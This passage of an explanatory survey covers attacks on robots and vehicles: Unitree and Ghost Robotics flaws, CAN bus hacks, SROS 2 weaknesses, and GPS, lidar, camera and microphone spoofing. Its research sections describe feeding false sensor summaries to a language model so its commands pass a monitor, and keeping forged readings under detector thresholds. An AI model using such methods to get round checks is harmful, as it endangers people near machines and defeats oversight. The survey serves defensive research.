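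The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) makes clear that an attacker using this route needed a valid Unitree account, although Paganini notes that a free one was enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) gives the route a severity of 7.7 and records it as needing no credentials, which is slightly too strong.

Laflamme warns that an intruder with root access could replace the robot's AI models, alter how it perceives and moves, or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. He showed that one hijacked G1 could attack another, but he had only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse.

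Unitree added an ownership check to its cloud that blocks the Bluetooth route as Laflamme published it. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. On 28 August, The Hacker News found no firmware release that Unitree's guidance confirmed as fixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote in December that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it. That article does not distinguish between the two routes, and the first does not depend on the flaw in the cloud, so a G1 owner should install the new firmware and also ask Unitree whether it closes the bridge.

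### The Vision 60

In October 2025, INCIBE published three flaws in the Ghost Robotics Vision 60. They give little reason to expect that robots used by police or soldiers are engineered more strictly than consumer robot dogs.

The most serious flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10, was in the link between the robot and its operator's tablet. The protocol was based on MAVLink and had no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record genuine traffic, work out how to imitate the tablet, and send any valid command from another computer. Operators can connect to the robot over Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network, so the attacker may not have needed to be nearby.

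The other two led to the robot's internal network. The Vision 60 has three network sockets and a USB-C port on its body, and its internal router gave an address to any device plugged in. An attacker with a minute alone beside the robot could attach a small Wi-Fi access point and continue from a distance. The phone app contained encrypted Wi-Fi and login credentials that an attacker could extract, and the login gave full control. The robot ran ROS 2 without authentication, so an attacker who got in either way could read all its data.

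In July 2026 INCIBE published three more flaws in version 5.5.0 of the control app. Two, the open control page and the lack of protection against message tampering on the local network, let an intruder steer the robot or shut the operator out. The third let an intruder with a modified app join an active session, watch the video and issue some commands while the real operator stayed connected and noticed nothing. A robot that accepts several controllers at once should show each operator who else is connected and let only one of them drive.

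Neither advisory lists a solution. The advisories cover different software versions, so they don't prove that Ghost Robotics left the October flaws unfixed. But the company was still shipping a control system without basic authentication nine months after INCIBE publicly described the same kind of fault.

### What happened to cars

Carmakers had met the same problem years earlier, in vehicles with no learned model. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a house miles away while a journalist drove it on a motorway. The Jeep's entertainment unit had a mobile internet connection, and a service on the unit accepted commands over it without a login. A separate chip linked the unit to the CAN buses and should have stopped it from reaching the brakes. But the chip accepted new firmware without checking a signature, so the researchers rewrote the firmware to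 send CAN messages of their choosing.

Researchers made a Fiat Chrysler car's accelerator useless on the motorway and disabled its brakes at low speed in a car park. They could turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse, because the controllers refused some commands outside the conditions they were meant for. Those simple checks on the car's state protected the driver more than anything on the bus did. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

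Thieves later found a method that needed no internet connection. In 2022 someone stole a Toyota RAV4 in London from Ian Tabor, a car-security researcher. He and the engineer Ken Tindell traced the theft to a device that criminals sold inside the case of a portable speaker. Thieves pulled the bumper aside, unplugged a headlight and connected the device to the CAN wires behind it. The device sent frames that falsely reported a valid key in the car. A gateway copied the report to the engine's bus, and the engine controller accepted it.

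The thieves did not have to break the encryption between the RAV4 and its key, however strong it may have been. The key receiver checked the key and then sent the result over a bus where any device could send the same message. The gateway was a confused deputy because it accepted messages from a headlight's wiring as if they came from the key receiver. AI-controlled machines have the same weakness when a model carefully checks a movement and then sends the command over a bus on which anyone can send another.

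### Turning on security in ROS 2

ROS 2 has had a remedy for years. SROS 2 is a set of tools that switches on the security functions of DDS. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), a description of the system's design, divides them into authentication, access control and encryption. In practice they work like this:

1. The robot's owner sets up a certificate authority and issues each participant a private key and a certificate.
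2. The owner signs a permission file for each participant that lists the topics it may publish or subscribe to.
3. When two participants meet, each checks the other's certificate and permissions.
4. They agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that encrypt and authenticate their messages.

The owner of the robot dog in the kitchen could let the navigation program publish walking speeds and allow the chatbot only to suggest destinations. A laptop that joined the Wi-Fi could do neither because it would have no certificate. These restrictions would have stopped strangers from sending programs to the Go2 over DDS or reading the Vision 60's internal data.

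The protection is weaker against an attacker who already controls one participant. Deng and colleagues tested that case in 2022, assuming that the owner had configured SROS 2 correctly and that one robot in a team was malicious. They extracted the communication functions from more than 500,000 lines of ROS 2 code, built a simplified formal model, and ran a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for rule violations. It found four flaws. The researchers confirmed them in simulation and on physical robots, where one malicious robot could read forbidden topics, send forbidden messages, shut down the whole system or make other robots crash.

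One flaw let a participant keep its access after the owner withdrew permission. Sabouri's survey, which counts three flaws rather than four, lists this one first. Deng's team reports on its project page, *secure sros2* (2022), that it repeated each attack 100 times and that ROS 2's developers added certificate revocation to the development version in July 2022. For a full repair, the team proposed a different encryption scheme in which only authorised participants can decrypt a message.

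Xia and colleagues later found further ways around SROS 2's restrictions. A program's permissions depend on the credential files that its settings point to. A malicious program could start a second program that did not inherit its restrictions, then attach stolen credential files to it. In one test case, a simulated office had two robots and two doors, and only one robot could open the private rooms. An attacker who took over that robot could copy its credential files to give other robots the same access. To cancel the copied files, the owner had to wait for them to expire or replace the security files on every machine and restart its programs.

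They also describe a confused deputy that leaks data. Suppose only the map program may read the camera, but it publishes a picture of the room to an open topic. A program without access to the camera can then read the picture there. SROS 2 controls access to each topic but does not track where the data goes next.

Another weak point is the bridge software that connects ROS 2 to its predecessor, ROS 1, which has no comparable security. Many large projects use the bridge to keep older parts working. Xia and colleagues showed that a restricted ROS 2 program could start an unrestricted program on the ROS 1 side, then use the bridge to send messages to protected ROS 2 topics. An owner who turns on SROS 2 but keeps the bridge therefore leaves a way to reach those topics.

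An attacker may not have to start inside the robot. Sabouri describes a 2025 demonstration in which altered copies of the SROS 2 tools sent out the secret keys as the owner created them, so the attacker also held the keys to the robot's strong encryption. The risk from third-party code is common. Xia and colleagues found that 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they sampled used packages from outside developers.

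SROS 2 is still worth using despite these problems. It forces an attacker who could otherwise just join the network to first take over an authorised program or steal its credentials, which is much harder. But the certificates have to distinguish between programs, because if every program on the robot shares one set of credentials, an attacker who hijacks the music player can command the legs.

Engineers also worry that encryption adds delay. Deng and colleagues call the overhead of their own encryption scheme acceptable on physical robots, but it may not be acceptable for every control loop. A controller that corrects a leg 500 times a second has 2 milliseconds per cycle to read the sensors, compute the forces and send the result. An encryption delay that nobody would notice on a camera feed might take up too much of that time. A robot can reasonably encrypt its video and maps but authenticate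 its motor commands without encrypting them, because a forged command is far more dangerous than an overheard one.

### Signing a drone's messages

Version 2 of MAVLink includes an optional "signature", which is a message authentication code rather than a digital signature. It adds 13 bytes to each message: 1 for the number of the radio link, 6 for a timestamp and 6 for the code. The receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is not newer than the last one from the same sender on that link, which prevents simple replay attacks.

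The extra bytes take time to transmit. A common telemetry radio setting sends 57,600 bits a second, with 10 bits on the line for each byte, so the signature adds

13 × 10 / 57,600 ≈ 0.0023 seconds

or about 2.3 milliseconds per message. A drone that follows a planned route will not suffer from that, though many messages a second could crowd a slow link. The signature does not hide anything, so an eavesdropper can still read the drone's position.

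Signing would have stopped a stranger from imitating the Vision 60's tablet, unless the key could be extracted from the app. It helps much less when the attacker controls a member of the fleet. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk in which the security researcher Nick Aleks considered infecting one drone and using it against the others or their ground station, since they communicate and trust one another. If the whole fleet shares a signing key, the infected drone can sign orders that appear to come from the station.

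A separate key for each drone prevents that imitation, but the station will still accept messages from the infected drone because they are authentic. The station's software has to treat a position report from its own aircraft as carefully as it would a file from the internet.

### Short codes on a short message

A classic CAN frame carries only 8 bytes of data, so a full 16-byte authentication code does not fit and carmakers shorten it. One standard arrangement uses 3 bytes (24 bits) for the code and 1 byte for the last byte of a counter, which leaves 4 bytes for data. If the data needs all 8 bytes, the sender has to transmit the code and counter in a separate frame, which occupies a bus running at 500,000 bits a second for at least another 0.15 milliseconds.

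A short code is easier to guess. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* possible codes, and an attacker who tries *r* random codes a second needs on average

*T* = 2^*b* / *r*

seconds for one success. For 24 bits and 100 guesses a second, that is 16,777,216 / 100 ≈ 167,772 seconds, or about 47 hours. The attacker has an even chance after roughly 32 hours. An attacker with hidden devices in 1,000 cars, who does not mind which car fails first, can expect a success somewhere in under three minutes.

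Longer codes and slower guessing both help:

| Code length | Average time at 100 guesses a second | Average time at 1 guess a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 47 hours | 194 days |
| 32 bits | 497 days | 136 years |
| 48 bits (as in MAVLink) | 89,000 years | 8.9 million years |

Both ends include the counter's full value when they compute the code, although the frame carries only the last byte. This stops an attacker from replaying a genuine "release the brake" frame, which would require no guessing. It also means that a lucky guess gets only one frame accepted, and the next forgery takes another 47 hours on average. That is good protection for a message that has to arrive fifty times a second to have any effect, but a single forged frame may be enough to unlock a door.

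Limiting the rate of guesses can also block genuine messages. A controller cannot tell a bad guess from a genuine frame until it checks the code, so if it stops checking after ten failures, it also stops accepting the real sender's frames. An attacker could use this to block the brake pedal's messages. This matters less on CAN, because a device on the bus can already drown out other frames by sending constant high-priority ones. Either way, the controller needs a safe response when messages stop arriving, such as slowing the machine down. For a new design, it is better to use a newer version of CAN that carries up to 64 bytes per frame, which leaves room for a code too long to guess in practice.

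Authenticated frames would have defeated the device behind the RAV4's headlight because the device had no key. They would have protected the Jeep less if the chip that the researchers rewrote had held a key for the messages they wanted to send, because the chip, as a genuine part of the car, would have given those messages valid authentication codes.

### Dividing the network

Some programs will be hijacked, so a designer also has to limit what each one can reach. Network segmentation divides a machine into separate networks joined by gateways that forward only a short list of permitted messages. The phone app and chatbot might share one network, the cameras and planner another, and the motors a third. Segmentation is also a practical way to protect old Modbus equipment that cannot run the encrypted version of the protocol. The owner leaves the controller as it is and puts a gateway in front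 of it that accepts only authenticated requests from one or two computers.

The Jeep and the RAV4 both had separate networks, and attackers crossed between them through the part that joined them. A gateway therefore has to verify its own firmware and must not be reprogrammable from the less trusted side. It should also check where each message came from. A message about the car key should come from the key receiver's branch of the wiring, so if the headlight was on a different branch, a gateway with this check could have rejected the thieves' messages. The gateway should also check the machine's state, so that a robot can accept a new motor setting on its charger but reject the same setting while walking.

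Some connections have to exist for the machine to be useful. The warehouse cart's chatbot must be able to send a destination across the gateway, or nobody could ask for tiles at bay six. Suppose the gateway allows destinations but blocks speeds, firmware and motor settings, and an intruder takes over the chatbot's software. The intruder can't make the cart speed by sending commands to its wheels, but can still send it to any bay at its normal speed, carrying a pallet.

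## Feeding false measurements to a machine

A gateway that checks every sender can still pass on a false distance, because the reading may come from a genuine lidar. An attacker who falsifies measurements doesn't need to send any commands. The machine's own planner and controller produce the harmful movement, and the logs show both working normally.

### Three places where a falsehood can enter

Suppose the robot dog in the kitchen is walking to the back door and a child is sitting on the floor two metres ahead. The lidar sends out pulses of light, times the echoes and turns the times into distances. Cables and middleware carry the distances to the main computer. If a language model chooses the robot's movements, another program first reduces thousands of distances to a few words, such as "front: obstacle at 2 metres, left: clear". An attacker can hide the child from the robot at any of these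 stages.

| Where the falsehood enters | Example | What the attacker needs | Does the sensor's signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signal, before the sensor | Light shone into the lidar | To be within range of the sensor | No |
| Wire, bus or middleware, after the sensor | A forged distance message | Access to the wiring or internal network | Yes, if the sensor signs the reading before sending it |
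| Written summary given to the model | "Obstacle" changed to "clear" | Permission to write the summary or the data behind it | Only for the readings, not for the summary itself |

Cryptography cannot stop someone from shining light into the lidar, as the warehouse visitor did with a lamp. According to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), such an attack is also hard for the sensor to recognise because the attacker never touches the sensor or interferes with its digital data.

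Signing works against messages forged on the wire, where most buses and middleware carry no proof of the sender. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes HitM, an attack that intercepts a camera's data before the operating system processes it. The computer can reject the altered pictures only if the camera itself signs its output, and the same is true when a device inserted in the camera's cable alters them.

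The lidar's signature cannot cover the written summary, because the lidar did not write it. The summary is protected by limiting which programs may write to it. In a well-designed robot only one program can, and it checks the signature on each reading before signing its own text. That program will still sign a false summary if the lidar measured false distances. Liu and colleagues place the entry point of such an attack at the sensor, even though the model reads only words.

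### Why safety training does not help

A machine chooses an action *a* using its picture *s* of the real surroundings *x*. Safety training teaches a model to choose actions for which *H*(*a*, *s*), the harm *a* would do if the picture were true, is small. The actual harm is *H*(*a*, *x*). If a child is in the kitchen with a robot and an attacker removes the child from *s*, walking forward looks harmless to the model but is dangerous. A model trained to avoid harm will then cause it, even though its decision was right for the information it had. More safety training would reduce *H*(*a*, *s*) further but would not change the difference between *s* and *x*.

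A more cautious model might slow down whenever it was uncertain. That helps if the false reading looks doubtful, but a forged reading can look as clean as a real one. A cautious machine will also stop for a false obstacle that a reckless one would ignore. A model might detect that its camera and lidar disagree, but that is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

In a VLA, a small error can grow. Liu and colleagues describe how a distorted image changes the start of a movement, which changes the camera's position, and the new view leads to the next error. The initial distortion can be accidental. Feng and colleagues point out that an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure as a hostile laser pulse.

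### Satellite positioning

A GPS receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals. For each satellite *i*, at a known position *gᵢ*, the measured time *tᵢ* satisfies

*c* · *tᵢ* = |*p* − *gᵢ*| + *c* · *b*

where *c* is the speed of light, *p* the receiver's position and *b* the error of its clock. There are four unknowns (three coordinates and *b*), so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a travel time changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

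Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them in noise, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing, which replaces them with false signals, is worse because the receiver keeps reporting a position without warning of a problem. University of Texas researchers demonstrated this in 2013 on a yacht, with its owner's consent. They gradually replaced the real signals with their own, and the crew steered off course to correct a drift that had not happened. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey that includes the yacht test, also lists later open-source equipment for generating false signals, so spoofing no longer requires a specialist laboratory.

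Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed civilian navigation messages since 2025, which makes the messages much harder to forge. But a receiver also uses each signal's arrival time to calculate its position, so an attacker can still mislead it by rebroadcasting a genuine signal slightly late. The delay makes the signal's travel time wrong without invalidating the signature.

Satellite positioning is the only kind of sensor with extensive evidence of interference outside experiments. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and analysts at the maritime data company Windward blamed GPS interference. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's civil aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and that a separate working group estimated that 41,000 flights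 met spoofed signals in a single month. The first figure counts events and the second estimates flights, so they do not show a trend.

On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, reported that their GPS had failed. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) found that one container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. The disruption lasted about an hour and affected an area more than 100 miles across, but every ship reached port safely. The likely cause was a scheduled GPS test at an American sea range.

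Goward heads the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for alternatives to GPS. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) describes interference with Dutch aviation on 9 November and suggests, on circumstantial evidence, that a Russian ship was the source. Some of the warnings also come from companies that sell related products. *No direction home* (Combs, 2026) reports a surge in navigation problems and a remedy proposed by the chief executive of TrustPoint, a navigation company. Aviation Week's *Skyband Puts Numbers To GPS Jamming Faced By Business Aviation* relies on figures from a company whose product alerts pilots to jamming.

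Barodzka (2026) explains in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* that public interference maps use data that aircraft broadcast, and that readers often misunderstand them. An aircraft at 10 kilometres can have a line of sight to a transmitter some 350 kilometres away, while hills and buildings may shield a delivery robot in the same region. The maps can therefore exaggerate the danger to machines on the ground, and can also miss a small transmitter in a car park.

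The ships and airliners in these cases had crews who could look out of the window or use other instruments, but a delivery drone has only the alternatives its designers gave it.

### LiDAR

A lidar measures distance *d* from the time *t* that a pulse of light takes to go out and return:

*d* = *c* · *t* / 2

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of its own light, so a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. An attacker can send light that the lidar mistakes for its own echo, making it register a wall that is not there. They can also swamp the true echoes so that the lidar misses a real object.

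Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS security conference, 2025). They placed an automatically aimed laser device beside a private road, with a pedestrian standing 10 metres from it and 2 metres outside the driving lane. A car with a lidar on its roof approached at up to 60 km/h. The attack began at a distance of 110 metres and was meant to hide the pedestrian from the detection software.

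The team tested two lidars in this way. One of them, the AT128, uses pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar gives its pulses a pattern so that it can recognise its own echoes. At 60 km/h the results were:

| Car's distance from the pedestrian | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Livox Horizon: hidden by attack | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: hidden by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
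| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The distances matter because a car needs room to stop. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres a second), with firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs

16.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 20 metres

plus about 8 metres if the software takes half a second to react. A car that first detected a pedestrian in its lane at 20 metres would hit them at nearly 40 km/h.

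The result for the Livox Horizon is strong, because the software always found the pedestrian at 20 to 40 metres when there was no attack. The AT128 result is much weaker evidence at close range, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 and 30 metres, with or without the attack.

The 96% figure rests on only about two dozen pictures if the lidar produces ten a second, because the car made four runs at each speed and covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. If each picture independently had a 96% chance of hiding the pedestrian, the chance that all six pictures from one run would hide the pedestrian would be 0.96⁶, or about 78%. That is still alarming, though real failures tend to come in clusters and a car may need several sightings before it brakes.

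A person drove the car in these high-speed tests. The team tested the attack's effect on self-driving software with a small vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at no more than 5 km/h during the attack. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that existed only in its data. No test combined high speed with self-driving, so the claim that a self-driving car would crash at 60 km/h is an inference from two separate experiments. That inference seems fair for a vehicle that relies on lidar alone.

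Newer lidars are harder to fool. Many vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot place a false wall by predicting the next pulse. Fingerprinting, which gives the pulses a recognizable pattern, makes it harder to erase objects. Sato and colleagues note that lidar makers can strengthen it only so far, because a more complex pattern takes more laser light, which could harm people's eyes.

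An attacker can also falsify the car's position without hiding any objects. Some vehicles locate themselves by matching lidar readings to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) calculated where along a route this matching was most fragile and attacked there. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in all three popular positioning methods tested.

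Radio interference is easier to aim than a laser but has a shorter range. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), researchers in a following car pointed an antenna at the lidar on the vehicle ahead. They hid a chosen object from the lidar in more than 80% of attempts, but only within 4 metres and below 10 km/h. A driver would probably notice a car that close behind, but a driverless delivery cart has no one on board to see it.

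### Cameras, microphones and motion sensors

Many cameras read a picture row by row instead of all at once. A laser that flickers while the camera is reading lights up some rows and misses others, which leaves coloured stripes across the picture. A steady, bright laser blinds the camera instead.

Microphones can pick up signals that people can't hear. A microphone's electronics can turn suitably modulated ultrasound back into speech, and in 2017 researchers used this to send inaudible commands to phones from under two metres away. Others later found that a laser of varying brightness makes a microphone produce the same signal as a voice, and they sent commands to smart speakers from as far as 110 metres away. The laser needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, while ultrasound spreads out.

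The gyroscopes in phones and drones contain a tiny vibrating weight on springs, and rotation pushes the weight sideways. Sound at the weight's natural frequency pushes it too, so the gyroscope registers a rotation that never happened. In 2015, researchers at KAIST in South Korea tested 15 types of gyroscope with an ordinary loudspeaker and found that seven were sensitive to such sound. They then attached a speaker to each of two drones, and one of the drones lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. An attacker on the ground would need a much louder sound.

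The false rotation went straight to the drone's flight controller, as it would to the robot dog's motion controller.

### A robot arm under attack

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how false sensor readings affect vision-language-action models (VLAs). The researchers simulated six known attacks on cameras and two on microphones while four VLAs performed a large set of household tasks in a simulator. They then repeated the attacks on a real Franka robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. The arm had to pick up a block and put it down, and each model had ten attempts under each attack.

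| Condition on the real arm | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinds the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projector adds a false image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser adds coloured stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Radio interference adds stripes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Radio interference cuts the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blurs the picture | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
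| Ultrasound drowns the instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Hidden voice adds "do not move" | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under the six camera attacks, the models completed 12 of 240 attempts, or 5%, compared with 33 of 40 without an attack. The blurring attack targeted the built-in gyroscope that some cameras use to steady their pictures. When sound shakes the gyroscope, the camera corrects for a movement that did not occur.

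The two radio attacks belong to the second entry point because they disturbed the link that carries the picture from the camera's chip, although the attacker never touched a wire. A signature made inside the camera would reveal the damage but could not restore the picture.

In the microphone tests, OpenVLA-OFT, which the researchers describe as better at following instructions, failed every time a hidden voice told it not to move, while the two π0 models mostly carried on. In the simulator, these models could often complete a task without the instruction, apparently because they had memorised which task went with which scene. A robot that ignores false orders for this reason may also ignore real ones.

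Lu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the task failed, so an arm that froze counted the same as one that hit something. They saw the arm drop objects, collide with things, grasp the wrong object and move erratically. They report no attack that steered the arm into a harmful movement the attacker chose, so disrupting a VLA is evidently much easier than controlling one through its camera.

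They also write that the simulated and physical results agree strongly, but the projector results do not. π0 completed 77% to 98% of its tasks even at the strongest simulated setting, but only one attempt in ten on the real arm. The team had trained the real-arm models on only an hour of demonstrations, which may have made them more fragile. Either way, a good score in simulation is weak evidence that a physical robot will withstand the same attack.

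As a defence, the team mixed distorted pictures into the training data. Under medium-strength blurring, OpenVLA's success rate in the simulator rose from almost zero to between 8% and 67%, depending on the type of task. It improved much less with cut pictures. The team trained and tested on the same six attacks, so the gain may not carry over to others. Such training can also do harm, because a model that learns to tolerate coloured light may learn to disregard colour, which it needs when somebody asks for the red cup.

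### False words about the surroundings

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested the third entry point on a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2. A program sorted 360 lidar distances into eight directions, described each as clear or close, and put the description into the standing instructions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model then chose whether to drive forward, turn or stop. Dorzhiev used a second program to publish invented distances over the middleware, rather than shining a laser at a sensor, and the first program turned those distances into words.

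The test used three false pictures, each repeated 30 times. A picture showing an obstacle ahead made the robot turn left, and one showing obstacles all around made it stop. The robot also stopped when the picture showed a clear way ahead and obstacles in the other seven directions, although it could have driven on. The model did what the attacker wanted in all 90 runs.

Dorzhiev expected the 100% result because the model had no second source to check the description against, and a good driver turns away from an obstacle. The model's settings also removed nearly all randomness, so the experiment amounts to three tests on one model, each repeated 30 times. In another part of the study, a text attack on DeepSeek succeeded in all of the first five runs, but in only 61% of 100 runs. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs for such measurements, more than the lidar test had.

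None of the three false pictures made the robot hit anything. An attacker who wanted a collision would have to report a clear path where there was an obstacle, which Dorzhiev did not try. The set-up would not have prevented such an attack, because the model had no other view of the room.

Anyone who can publish false lidar readings on an unprotected ROS 2 network can also publish driving speeds, as Dorzhiev acknowledges. Falsifying the readings still helps the attacker because the commands then come from the model itself, so they pass any monitor that accepts the model's output. The logs afterwards indicate that the robot stopped because something was in its way. Dorzhiev had also built a filter to catch malicious instructions, but it inspected only the user's messages, not the description of the room.

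Authenticated middleware would have stopped this attack, because the invented readings came from a program with no right to publish them.

### Whether the attacks work outside the laboratory

There are good reasons to doubt that sensor attacks matter much in practice. Sato and colleagues report that nobody before them had demonstrated a laser attack on a lidar moving faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains that movement makes an attack hard because the attacker has to match the false signal to the vehicle's motion and sustain it in real time. For cameras, Liu and colleagues add that changes in viewing angle, lighting or automatic exposure can each spoil an attack that worked in a bench test.

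*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces each attack from the fooled sensor to its physical result. Hiding an object causes a collision only if the attack hides it almost continuously at close range and the car relies mainly on its lidar. Making a car brake hard with a false wall is easier, since a few pictures may be enough.

Commercial products can also differ from the systems that academics test. A summary on daily.dev describes research on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars, in which some attacks worked every time against one product but did not work against others. One reason was that the commercial systems store a sign's location once they detect it, so hiding the sign a moment later has little effect.

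The 2025 lidar tests resolve the objections about speed and aim, but only for a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. The objection about combined sensors remains. Sato and colleagues argue that several devices could attack several lidars, and that one device may be enough because lidars on the same car rarely scan the same area. But their self-driving vehicle used only its lidar to detect obstacles, so its crash does not show what a robotaxi with cameras and radar would do. The researchers also acknowledge that commercial cars may have defences of their own. They warned several companies before publishing.

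Phantom Menace, by contrast, found that several attacks did more damage on the real arm than in simulation. However, that arm was bolted in place, with the attackers' equipment set up around it.

The evidence therefore differs by sensor. Interference with satellite positioning happens over large areas and has disrupted real ships and aircraft. Attacks on lidar have worked on real roads, though nobody has shown a crash at speed. The attacks on cameras, microphones and gyroscopes have worked on real devices, mostly at short range or under conditions the researchers controlled.

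Speed and distance protect a car on a motorway far more than they protect a slow machine indoors. A warehouse cart moves at walking pace on a flat floor, along the same aisles every day, with its lidar always at the same height. An attacker three metres away could target that lidar more easily than one on a car moving at 60 km/h. Researchers have paid these machines little attention. Almost all the lidar attacks reviewed in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) were aimed at outdoor self-driving vehicles. The attacker would have to get into the building first and could be caught on camera, which probably deters more people than the difficulty of the attack.

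## What consistency checks on sensors can and cannot detect

A visitor who shines a lamp at a warehouse cart's lidar can change the distances it measures, but the false distances may not match the cart's movement. If the cart drives towards a wall at 1 metre a second, the wall should get 10 centimetres closer every tenth of a second. If the lidar suddenly places the wall four metres further away, something is wrong. This check needs no secret key and, unlike cryptography, can catch a signal that was already false when the sensor measured it.

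### Predicting the next reading

To predict a reading, engineers need a model of how the machine responds to commands. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) gives a simple version with one variable:

*y*[*t*+1] = *a* · *y*[*t*] + *b* · *u*[*t*] + *w*[*t*]

Here *y* is the measured quantity, *u* the command, *a* and *b* known numbers, and *w* a small random disturbance. For the cart, *y* is the distance to the wall and *u* is the speed. With ten checks a second, *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.1. If the cart is 5.00 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre a second, the model predicts a next reading of 4.90 metres. If the lidar reports 4.88, the residual (the reported reading minus the predicted one) is −0.02 metres. The computer raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a set threshold in either direction.

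A run of small errors can do as much harm as one large error, so many detectors also add up the squares of recent residuals. Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems*, describe the standard version, the chi-square detector. For one sensor it computes

*g* = Σ *r*² / *σ*²

over the last *T* readings, where *r* is the residual and *σ* its normal spread (the standard deviation). When nothing is wrong, *g* averages *T*. Suppose the cart's residuals have a spread of 2 centimetres and the detector adds up ten of them, so that *g* averages 10. If a false signal shifts every residual by 4 centimetres, the average rises to 50.

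### What false alarms cost

A cart that checks its sensors ten times a second runs 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them wrongly raise an alarm, the cart has 36 false alarms an hour, and a warehouse with 40 carts has 1,440. Real attacks are rare, so almost every alarm would be false, and the staff would soon switch the check off.

A higher threshold reduces the number of alarms but lets larger errors pass. For a single residual with a spread of 2 centimetres, the choice looks like this:

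| Threshold | Largest error that passes | False alarms for one cart |
|---|---|---|
| 3.29 *σ* | 6.6 cm | 36 an hour |
| 4 *σ* | 8 cm | 2.3 an hour |
| 5 *σ* | 10 cm | One every two days |
| 6 *σ* | 12 cm | One every 1.6 years |

These figures assume the errors follow a bell curve. Real lidars also give occasional very inaccurate readings because of glass, dust or reflections, so the number of alarms would be higher.

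Another option is to raise the alarm only after three failed checks in a row. If the errors were independent, a 0.1% error rate would give about one false alarm in three years. But errors may not be independent, since a dusty lens can spoil many readings in a row, and the rule misses any attack that lasts only two readings. Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often a defence intervenes and how well the robot still does its normal work, along with the gain in safety.

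### Staying under the threshold

An attacker who knows roughly where the threshold lies can stay below it. Suppose the cart accepts any residual up to 10 centimetres. An attacker who adds 5 centimetres to each reading passes every check and moves the apparent wall by half a metre a second. The chi-square detector would catch this, because *g* would rise to about 72. But if the attacker adds only half a centimetre each time, *g* rises from 10 to about 10.6, which is well within its normal variation. The apparent wall then takes 20 seconds to move a metre. The chi-square detector therefore makes the attack ten times slower, which may be enough to protect a cart that reaches the wall in five seconds but not a drone on an hour's flight.

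In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents attack and defend a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk 3 metres. Some agents wrote attacks that put false sensor readings or competing motor commands on the robot's internal network. Another agent wrote a filter for incoming readings. After each of eight rounds, both sides could read the code their opponents had just used.

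Early on, the filter rejected large false tilts, so an attacker increased the false tilt gradually and the robot still fell. The defender lowered the largest tilt the filter accepted from 0.35 to 0.22 radians (20 to 13 degrees), and the robot then reached its goal in two of three runs. In later rounds, one attacker kept a false rotation reading just under the filter's limit, and another changed the reported position slowly enough to pass the filter's speed check.

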